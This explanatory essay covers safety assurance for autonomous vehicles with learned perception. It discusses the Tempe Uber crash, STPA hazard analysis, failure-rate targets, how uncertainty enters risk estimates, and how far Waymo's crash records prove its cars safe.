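*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives structural reasons to expect open-loop and closed-loop tests to disagree. An open-loop test scores a planner in situations that an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that resulted from its own earlier actions. The survey recommends using at least one test of each kind, and the evidence supports this better than choosing only one.

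### The same perception with a different controller

A more direct test of the system-level argument keeps the perception errors fixed and changes another part of the system. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated car that should stay 5 metres behind another. It replaces the camera and detector with a *perception error model*, which adds random noise to every measurement of distance and speed and produces periods when the car ahead goes undetected.

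Each of these periods lasted a quarter of a second on average. In the easier setting, the detector then worked for two seconds on average before the next period, so it missed the car ahead 11% of the time. In the harder setting, it worked for only a third of a second and missed the car 43% of the time.

In the easier setting, all four controllers kept the distance stable. In the harder one, where the car ahead also kept changing its speed, only the paper's own controller, designed around the error model, did so. Among the other three, collisions occurred after about four and seven seconds. Perception was equally bad for all four, so the difference came from the controllers.

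Yan and colleagues prove only that the successful controller keeps the average squared error below some limit, which does not rule out a collision. If the typical error in distance (the root mean square) were 1 metre, Chebyshev's inequality would allow an error of 5 metres or more, enough to close the gap, up to 4% of the time. The true figure would probably be much lower, but the proof does not show this. The designers also knew the error rates in advance, whereas on a real road these change with the weather.

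Miao and colleagues left the perception software and the controller as they were and inserted a correction between them:

1. The perception software reports the car's position in its lane and its distance from the car ahead.
2. A second neural network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of reports and true states, generates a set of true states that could lie behind this report.
3. A formula selects the riskiest state in the set, such as the one with the shortest distance.
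4. The controller acts as if that state were the true one.

They tested this in 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car finished all 54 safely. With ordinary camera-based perception, it finished only the nine in clear weather. With the correction, it finished 33 of the other 45, and these trips took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

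Both sides can find support in these results. Perfect perception would have prevented every failure, so someone who studied only the perception component would have been studying the source of the problem. Yet the same correction prevented failure in 6 of 15 scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. Miao and colleagues trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the predicted set. The controller may affect how often this happens, because it influences which states the car reaches.

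Miao and colleagues chose extreme weather for five of the six settings and report a single outcome for each scenario, so the 73% success rate is not a reliable forecast for real roads.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

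The misclassification is the part of the case closest to a learned component's error. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. Its software labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

Several other things helped to turn this error into a death:

- Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it did not recognise that she was crossing.
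- The designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.
- The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a deliberate one-second delay, meant to prevent needless braking, held back its response.
- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its computer was driving.
- The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at a phone.
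- Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one some months earlier.

The delay alone greatly increased the speed at impact. The car was travelling at about 69 km/h when the software recognised the danger, and it hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition, it would have hit her at roughly 25 km/h.

The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement does not mention the classifier's wrong labels. A single crash cannot show how often such factors combine, but a study of the classifier alone would have missed most of the factors in this one.

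### Hazard analysis for the whole car

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous combinations before they cause a crash. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from the idea that safety emerges from the interactions among people, machines and their surroundings. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps, which work as follows for the braking car.

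The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. Here the losses are deaths and injuries. One hazard is that the car gets too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, and another is that it brakes hard with traffic close behind. The system includes whatever the designers and operators can control to some degree, such as the detector, the brakes and the warnings to the driver.

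Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The brake manager controls the brakes, the driver can override it, and a team at the carmaker updates the software. Each controller has a way of making decisions and a model of what it controls. A person's model is a set of beliefs.

The third step is to look for commands that would be unsafe in some context. They include commands that a controller fails to give:

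| What the brake manager does | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Does not brake | A pedestrian is in the way and the driver is not braking | Too close to stop |
| Brakes at full power | The road is clear and a lorry follows closely | Hard braking in traffic |
| Starts to brake too late | The car can no longer stop in time | Too close to stop |
| Releases the brakes too early | The detector loses the pedestrian for a few frames | Too close to stop |

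Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. The brake manager might fail to brake for a pedestrian for any of these reasons:

- The pedestrian detector misses the person.
- The detector finds the person, but the anomaly detector rejects the image because the person's costume looks unlike anything in the training data.
- The driver, who could have braked instead, has come to rely on the system and looks away.
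- The update team never corrects a known type of miss, because the car records only the events in which it braked.

Only the first of these is an error by the pedestrian detector. The second involves a safeguard that designers added to prevent ghost braking. The analysts turn each scenario into a requirement. For example, the car must record every emergency stop that the driver makes but the system does not.

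Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, a program that doses insulin, and software that generates images from text. They found that the steps can be applied to learned components but need adapting, for instance because people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator. The work took considerable effort, with monthly meetings over eight months for the insulin program. Their evidence is mainly their own experience with the method, so it does not show whether STPA finds more hazards than other methods would, and it gives no probabilities.

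### From a target for the aircraft to a target for the detector

Once engineers know which failures of a component matter, they have to decide how rare those failures must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives this limit from a target for the whole aircraft. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area, using a neural network to look for No Entry signs in camera images.

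1. Aviation guidance permits a failure with minor effects about once in 1,000 flight hours, and the analysts judge a faulty warning to be minor because the pilots are also watching for signs.
2. A *fault tree*, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into larger ones, divides this allowance among the parts. After an adjustment for the number of signs and the length of a flight, the system may fail to confirm a sign on 2 flights in 10,000.
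3. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
4. If the misses are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

5. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the chance of failure to about 5 in 100,000.

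A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten would therefore be good enough. The acceptable miss rate also depends on the rest of the design. If 5 detections out of 12 were enough, the network could miss about 17% of images, but the system would raise more false alarms. The National Academies committee similarly describes choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the component's error rate, and the cost of dealing with its errors elsewhere in the design.

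The weak point is the assumption that consecutive images are independent. If the network always misses the same 10% of signs, it meets the requirement for single images but fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false, and argues that engineers may use it to set the requirements but not to verify them.

This defence holds only if the original target is also tested on whole sequences. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 2 flights in 10,000 would take about 15,000 independent taxi runs without a failure. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to check the miss rate for single images, but passing that check alone would not show that the aircraft meets its target.

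### What component evidence is still for

Someone who prefers to study the component could accept all four premises and still object that the whole system is even harder to cover. Its state includes everything the camera can see, plus the car's speed, the brakes, the road surface and the driver's attention. Yan and colleagues turned to mathematical analysis partly because no set of simulations can include every driving scenario.

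A system-level search can vary the movements of other road users instead of every pixel, which makes the search much smaller because movements have far fewer dimensions than images. Dietterich describes AdvSim, which makes a simulated car crash or drive badly by changing these movements. AdvSim raised the number of collisions by 376%, and retraining the driving software on the new cases reduced it again. Perception error models are another shortcut, but their results are only as good as the model of the errors.

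Rare accidents are a bigger obstacle to testing the system as a whole. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a freeway. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence from driving tests alone, a company would need about 300 million hours without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,000 lorries 34 years of driving day and night. Engineers therefore have to combine evidence about the parts, even if they think the whole system is the proper unit of analysis.

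Component tests are useful for other reasons too. In the experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues, networks with large offline errors always drove badly in simulation, so engineers could use an inexpensive offline test to reject a bad network early. The National Academies committee wants engineers to measure every learned component's errors separately in each driving scenario, using data an independent team has collected. These measurements also help engineers find the part to repair after a failure.

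A company that makes a general-purpose model faces a different difficulty, because its model has no single host system. Customers might build the same image model into a car, a warehouse robot and a phone. The company cannot analyse all these machines, but it can state how large the model's errors are under given conditions and leave each customer to check whether its own machine tolerates them.

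Miao and colleagues describe a formal version of such a statement, called a *perception contract*. For each true state $x$, the contract $M(x)$ lists the outputs that the perception software may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

$$h(x,e) \in M(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f\big(x, g(y)\big) \in R \;\text{ for every } y \in M(x)$$

Here $h$ is the perception software, $e$ the environment, such as the weather, and $g$ the controller. The function $f$ gives the next state, and $R$ is a set of safe states that a suitable controller can always keep the car within. A contract might allow the software to report any distance from 24 to 33 metres when the car ahead is 30 metres away. The supplier can check the first condition with labelled images, and the carmaker can check the second with a model of the car.

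The second condition can be proved, but support for the first still comes from data. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, the predicted set of states contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases, but their safety proof requires this in every case.

The four premises show that a claim about safety has to concern the whole system, but not that the evidence for it must come from testing the whole system. For rare accidents, most of the evidence cannot come from such tests.

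### Who belongs inside the boundary

The NTSB put most of the blame for the Tempe crash on people and organisations. Dietterich, following Leveson, treats safety as a control problem with several layers. Software controls the car, the driver watches the software, a team updates it, and regulators watch the company. Budget cuts and staff reductions can disturb such a system as much as a new kind of vehicle on the road. Organisations also tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation.

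The case for including the driver in the unit of analysis is strong. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control because the driver can still brake. That rating would be wrong if drivers had stopped paying attention, even if the detector had not changed.

The case for including the developing organisation is similar, since its managers decide how many operators ride in a test car and how quickly engineers investigate a near miss. But a boundary that includes managers could also include regulators and elected officials, even though an engineering team cannot change how a government works. Rismani and colleagues use the example of a company repairing a roof. The company can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof lies outside the boundary.

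By that standard, the boundary depends on who does the analysis. A supplier's analysis would include the detector and its training data, a carmaker's would also include the warnings and the updates, and a regulator's would include the carmaker. But control alone is too narrow a standard, because a carmaker may rely on drivers not to look at their phones even though it cannot control whether they do. Anything a safety case relies on should at least appear in it as an assumption, with somebody responsible for checking it.

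Analysts can easily include the developing organisation in an STPA diagram and examine what its managers know and which reports never reach them. Including it in a numerical estimate of risk is harder. A carmaker, for example, can measure how quickly drivers respond to a warning, but it has no comparable data on how often its own managers will cut a test programme.

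## How the two kinds of uncertainty enter a risk estimate

To express the risk of its fleet as a single figure, a carmaker has to combine things it has measured, such as drivers' reaction times, with things it can only guess, such as whether the software contains an undiscovered fault. Analysts can express both as probabilities and multiply them. The result may be a good average but still leave out most of what the carmaker needs to know.

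### Two fleets with the same average

Two carmakers each put 1,000 cars on the road for a year. In the first fleet, every car has a 1% chance of a dangerous failure, independently of the others. In the second, there is a 1% chance that all the cars share a defect that makes them fail, and otherwise none fails.

| | Independent failures | Possible shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
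| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 failures | 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance that two given cars both fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has an independent 1% chance of failing. In a second fleet of 1,000, analysts assign a 1% probability to a design defect that would make every car fail, and otherwise none would. The expected number of failures is 10 in both fleets, but the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 in the first and 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5 in the second. The uncertainty in the first fleet is aleatory, because the analysts know each car's chance of failing. In the second it is epistemic, because the design either has the defect or doesn't, and an inspection could find it.

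Most real fleets fall somewhere in between. If $n$ cars fail independently with a common probability $p$ that nobody knows exactly, the variance of the number of failures $N$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = \underbrace{n\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatory}} + \underbrace{n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If the best estimate of $p$ is 1%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, then for 1,000 cars the aleatory variance is about 10 and the epistemic variance is about 25. For 100,000 cars, they are about 1,000 and 250,000, which correspond to standard deviations of 31 and 500 failures. As the fleet grows, chance variation shrinks relative to the number of cars, but the error from a wrong estimate of $p$ grows in proportion to that number. This matters a great deal for learned components because a carmaker usually installs the same network in every car.

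### Chance inside, ignorance outside

Analysts can keep the two kinds apart with a simulation that has two levels. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes the method, known as two-dimensional Monte Carlo, and mentions a study of dangerous bacteria in farm-pasteurised milk as a typical application. For a braking car, it would run as follows:

1. Draw a value for each quantity that is fixed but unknown, such as the detector's miss rate, from a distribution that expresses what the engineers believe about it.
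2. Hold these values constant and simulate many years of driving, letting chance decide when pedestrians step out and which of them the detector misses.
3. Record how the number of collisions varies from year to year.
4. Go back to the first step and draw new values.

The output is a family of distributions, one for each state of affairs the engineers consider possible. Producing it takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 draws in the outer loop with 10,000 simulated years each add up to 10 million simulated years. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) replaces the slow simulation with a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) avoids the nested loops by treating the unknown quantities as additional inputs to one larger problem.

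When engineers cannot give a believable distribution for an unknown quantity, only a range, they can use a *probability box*. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) describes this as a lower and an upper bound on a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a result at or below each value.

Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000 and that the driver stops in time in half of the cases that the braking system misses, but that the engineers know only that the miss rate is between 2% and 10%. Over a million trips a year, the expected number of collisions is therefore between 1 and 5, and the formula for rare independent failures gives these bounds:

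| Collisions in a year | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 2 or fewer | 12% | 92% |
| 5 or fewer | 62% | 99.9% |
| 10 or fewer | 98.6% | almost 100% |

The gap between the two columns comes from epistemic uncertainty. If the engineers measured the miss rate exactly, they would need only one column, but the number of collisions would still vary from year to year.

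The choice between a range and a distribution matters a lot when there are many unknowns. Suppose each of ten parts delays braking by an unknown amount between 0 and 0.1 seconds, so the total delay is between 0 and 1 second. An analyst who instead treats the ten delays as independent and every value as equally likely will conclude with 95% confidence that the total is between 0.32 and 0.68 seconds. No measurement supports that narrower range. If one overloaded processor causes all ten delays, they could easily all be close to the maximum.

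*Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) warns that most computational techniques encourage this mistake because they require the user to choose a distribution for every uncertain quantity. The warning applies especially to regulatory assessments, where the result may depend on that choice.

Bounds have the opposite weakness. A regulator learns very little from hearing that braking takes between 0 and 1 second longer than planned. This may be one reason probability boxes remain a specialist tool. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, found that ordinary probabilistic methods still predominate in the literature. They left probability boxes out of their main classification because it focuses on methods that risk managers commonly use.

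### Whether one probability is enough for a decision

A Bayesian who averages over everything unknown would give a car in either fleet a 1% chance of failing. If every failure does the same harm, the expected harm is also the same, so there seems to be no reason to treat the fleets differently.

The average is enough for some decisions, such as those of a carmaker that has to release all 1,000 cars at once and whose losses rise in proportion to the number of failures. But losses often rise faster than the number of failures. A city whose hospitals can treat 50 seriously injured people a day could cope with the first fleet's failures even if they all happened on the same day, but would be overwhelmed if the second fleet's defect appeared on one day.

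As Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue, the distinction also helps someone who can postpone part of the decision. Suppose the carmaker releases ten cars for a year and holds back the other 990. If the cars could share a defect, the trial is certain to reveal any such defect, and the carmaker can then repair the rest, which reduces the expected total from 10 failures to 0.1. In the fleet with independent failures, the same trial achieves almost nothing, because the other 990 cars are still expected to have 9.9 failures however the first ten perform.

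Bayesian theory covers both cases, provided the analysts keep the joint distribution of all the failures, and the two-level calculation is one way of keeping it. The examples show that analysts should not reduce the estimate to a single number before they know which decision it will serve.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, criticise the separation from the other side. They say that the distinction is often an illusion, and that it helps people to ignore doubts about a safety argument. In their example, a new system comes with an argument that it has an accident on at most one flight in a million, and the assessors are 90% confident that the argument is correct. Common practice is then to treat the claim as simply true. But the real risk on the first flight could be as high as

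$$p_L\, q_L + (1-p_L)\, q_H$$

where $p_L$ is the confidence in the argument, $q_L$ the accident probability that it claims, and $q_H$ the accident probability if the argument is wrong. Nobody knows $q_H$. In the worst case it is 1, and the risk is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1, or about one in ten.

Safe operation soon lowers this figure, because a system that was certain to crash would have done so. Taking the least favourable value of $q_H$ at each stage, Bayes' rule gives:

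| Flights so far, all safe | Highest possible risk on the next flight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 in a million |

A second, more modest argument can lower the bound on risk for early flights. If the assessors are sure that even a faulty system would crash on no more than one flight in 1,000, the risk on the first flight is at most about 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 safe flights, this argument hardly lowers the bound any further. Bishop and colleagues also recommend expanding a fleet gradually, so that few vehicles are exposed while doubts are greatest.

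They concede that keeping the two kinds apart might have social benefits, such as preventing some forms of corruption in the approval process. Their numbers are a good reason to report the doubt, but not a reason to merge it with the chance of an accident. An airline that saw only a combined figure of "one in ten" could not tell whether it needed a safer aircraft or stronger evidence that the aircraft was safe.

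### A network with an undecided column

Gansch and Adee use a *Bayesian network* to show how all three kinds of uncertainty can enter one small calculation. In this type of diagram, arrows connect causes to effects, and a table gives the probability of each effect. Unlike a standard fault tree, which assumes that a given combination of causes either always or never produces a failure, a network can also represent a cause that produces one only sometimes.

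Their example has one arrow, from the object in front of a car to what the car's perception software reports. The designers considered only cars and pedestrians. They expect 60% of objects to be cars and 30% to be pedestrians, and they reserve 10% for anything they have not thought of. These proportions represent aleatory uncertainty, and the reserved share stands for ontological uncertainty, the unknown unknowns. The table for the software reads:

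| Actual object | Reports car | Reports pedestrian | Undecided | Reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Car | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The "undecided" column holds the analysts' epistemic uncertainty and is never an output of the software. In 5% of encounters with a pedestrian, the analysts know the software will report either a car or a pedestrian but cannot say which. In evidence theory, the branch of mathematics this method borrows from, the 0.9 is the *belief* that the software recognises a pedestrian, and 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 is the *plausibility*.

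The share of all encounters in which a pedestrian is present but not recognised is 0.3 × (0.005 + 0.045) = 0.015 if the software gets every undecided case right, and 0.3 × (0.005 + 0.045 + 0.05) = 0.03 if it gets them all wrong. Further testing would narrow this range. If the tests showed that the software recognises four fifths of the undecided pedestrians, the share would be 0.3 × (0.005 + 0.045 + 0.01) = 0.018.

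The printed row for unknown objects mistakenly adds up to 0.9 instead of 1. The missing 0.1 amounts to 1% of all encounters. The mistake does not affect the result for pedestrians, which uses only the pedestrian row. As printed, the table implies that an unknown object is present and the software reports nothing in 7% of all encounters, which rises to 8% if the missing 0.1 belongs under "Reports nothing". Either figure is far higher than the 1.35% of encounters in which a pedestrian is present and the software reports nothing.

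The largest entry in the calculation therefore depends on the least supported number, the 10% reserved for unknown objects. Designers cannot measure the frequency of things they have never thought of, but they could replace the guess with a Good–Turing estimate from a log of encounters. Many of the unknown objects may also be harmless, such as plastic bags.

When a second sensor is added, the network also needs to represent any causes of error that the two perception chains share. If the second chain has the same table as the first and makes its errors independently, the fraction of encounters in which both fail to recognise a pedestrian is between 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.00075 and 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003. If both chains learned from the same flawed dataset, they may fail on the same pedestrians, and the fraction could still be as high as 0.03. Gansch and Adee would represent the dataset as a common cause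 with arrows to both chains. They admit that the tables grow quickly with the size of the network. An effect with three causes that can each take four values needs 64 rows.

### The acceptance condition and the gap

Once analysts have an estimate, they have to compare it with a limit. Burton and Herd (2023) write the comparison as a condition on the learned component:

$$\frac{\text{probability of inputs where } A(i) \text{ and } G(i, M(i)) \text{ both hold}}{\text{probability of inputs where } A(i) \text{ holds}} \;\ge\; AC$$

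Here $i$ is an input and $M(i)$ is the model's output for it. $A$ is the set of assumptions about the operational design domain and the rest of the system, and $G$ is the guarantee that the output must satisfy, such as locating a dangerous object to within 20 centimetres. The probabilities describe how often each input occurs in operation. $AC$ is the lowest tolerable probability that the model fulfils its guarantee (Burton, 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*).

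Nobody can calculate the left-hand side, because nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs. Engineers therefore estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures in a test set by the number of tests. Burton and Herd call the difference between this estimate and the actual failure rate the "assurance gap".

The gap can be large even when the tests are plentiful. In an invented case, the detector must find at least 99% of pedestrians. It misses 0.2% of them by day and 10% at dusk:

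| | Share by day | Share at dusk | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 98% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Road | 90% | 10% | 1.2% |

The detector passes the test but doesn't meet the requirement. With 10,000 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 0.5%, so the engineers would be confident in a wrong estimate. Another 100,000 tests in the same proportions would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

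Burton and Herd use a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow to show which kinds of uncertainty such an interval covers. The first level is chance, and the second is the statistical confidence in a measurement. The third is whether the evidence is valid and complete, which here includes the proportion of tests at dusk. The fourth is whether people know enough about how the system and its surroundings work to give reliable numbers at all. A confidence interval covers the first two levels, but the assurance gap depends mostly on the third and fourth.

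Engineers often cannot observe directly whether a guarantee holds, so they measure something related to it, such as the share of pedestrians found in single images. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) reports experiments in which single figures for common measures of this kind tended to overstate performance, and recommends calculating probable bounds instead. Burton also expects that counting failures will typically not be enough on its own, and wants evidence about why the model makes errors and how well other software catches them.

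The condition is useful because a team has to write down its assumptions to apply it, but a car that satisfies it can still be dangerous. The condition excludes every input that violates the assumptions, so if a car with a detector designed for clear daylight drives into fog and hits somebody, the crash doesn't count as a violation. It also counts every broken guarantee equally, whether or not anyone was in danger. To estimate risk, analysts also need the probability that the assumptions fail and the severity of each kind of failure.

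### What a record without failures proves

The most convincing evidence about actual failure rates comes from operation, but for rare failures it accumulates slowly. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. This chance drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is called the *rule of three*. For example, 300 test images without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is less than 1%. The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ after one failure and about $6.3/n$ after two.

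*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made the consequences for cars widely known. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its automated cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

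Robotaxi companies have since reached distances of this order. A 2025 paper by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the rule of three would only give an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human average in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

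More frequent outcomes allow much firmer conclusions. Waymo counts crashes involving a serious injury or death, regardless of fault, and compares them with police records of human drivers in the same areas. Its percentages imply 3 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, where average human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, so luck cannot explain the difference.

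In three cities, Waymo's cars had no such crash, and its comparison shows a reduction of 100% in each. The rule of three shows how different these results are:

| City | Million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, average human drivers would have a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash, so the city's record is weak evidence by itself. Austin is borderline, because Waymo's two-sided intervals replace the 3 in the rule with about 3.7, which raises the city's upper bound to about the human figure.

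IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from July 2026, used a different measure, crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty range for that reduction from chance alone is roughly 59% to 75%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying paper, explains that the researchers had to read each crash narrative and judge whether the crash was reportable. The range does not account for errors in those judgements.

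All these intervals assume that future driving will resemble past driving. Waymo points out that its present cities get little snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about snowy roads. The human benchmark leaves out freeways and cannot be matched to Waymo's driving by time of day. Most of the recorded miles may also come from software versions that no longer run. Quartz reported in 2026 that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. For the kind of driving it covers, the record is good evidence that the cars cause serious harm less often than average human drivers. But a shared defect that appears only in snow could still affect every car in the fleet.

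### Known and unknown hazardous conditions

For estimating risk, the automotive standard ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four groups, by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It also separates discovering hazards from correcting them. According to Burton and Herd, the standard requires acceptance criteria, which developers can express as tolerable accident rates. Burton adds that developers need *validation targets*, measurable results that support the claim that the system meets these criteria.

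For a learned component, a known triggering condition is an input that engineers know will expose a weakness. An unknown one is an input they considered in neither training nor testing, perhaps because they thought some feature was irrelevant or because the surroundings changed. Burton and Herd wrote in 2023 that this way of thinking formed the basis of ISO/PAS 8800, a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that was then in development. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which it can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.

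The known and unknown parts of the risk need different calculations. In an invented example, engineers list hazardous conditions and estimate that these will still cause 0.2 dangerous failures per million hours after corrections. Test cars have driven 3 million hours without meeting a hazardous condition outside the list. By the rule of three, such conditions occur at most once per million hours. If each one led to a dangerous failure, the total failure rate would be at most 1.2 per million hours.

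| Next step | Upper limit per million hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Eliminate every known failure | 1.0 |
| Drive another 3 million hours and find nothing new | 0.7 |

In this example, more driving lowers the limit further than eliminating the known failures does, but only eliminating the failures makes the car safer. A team that looked only at the total could easily choose more driving by mistake.

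The limit on unknown conditions is valid only if the test cars drive where customers will drive and somebody notices each new hazard, even when nothing goes wrong. If the cars meet a new hazard, the engineers add it to the list and correct the software. Strictly speaking, they must then restart the count of hours, because the corrected software may have weaknesses that the old version did not.
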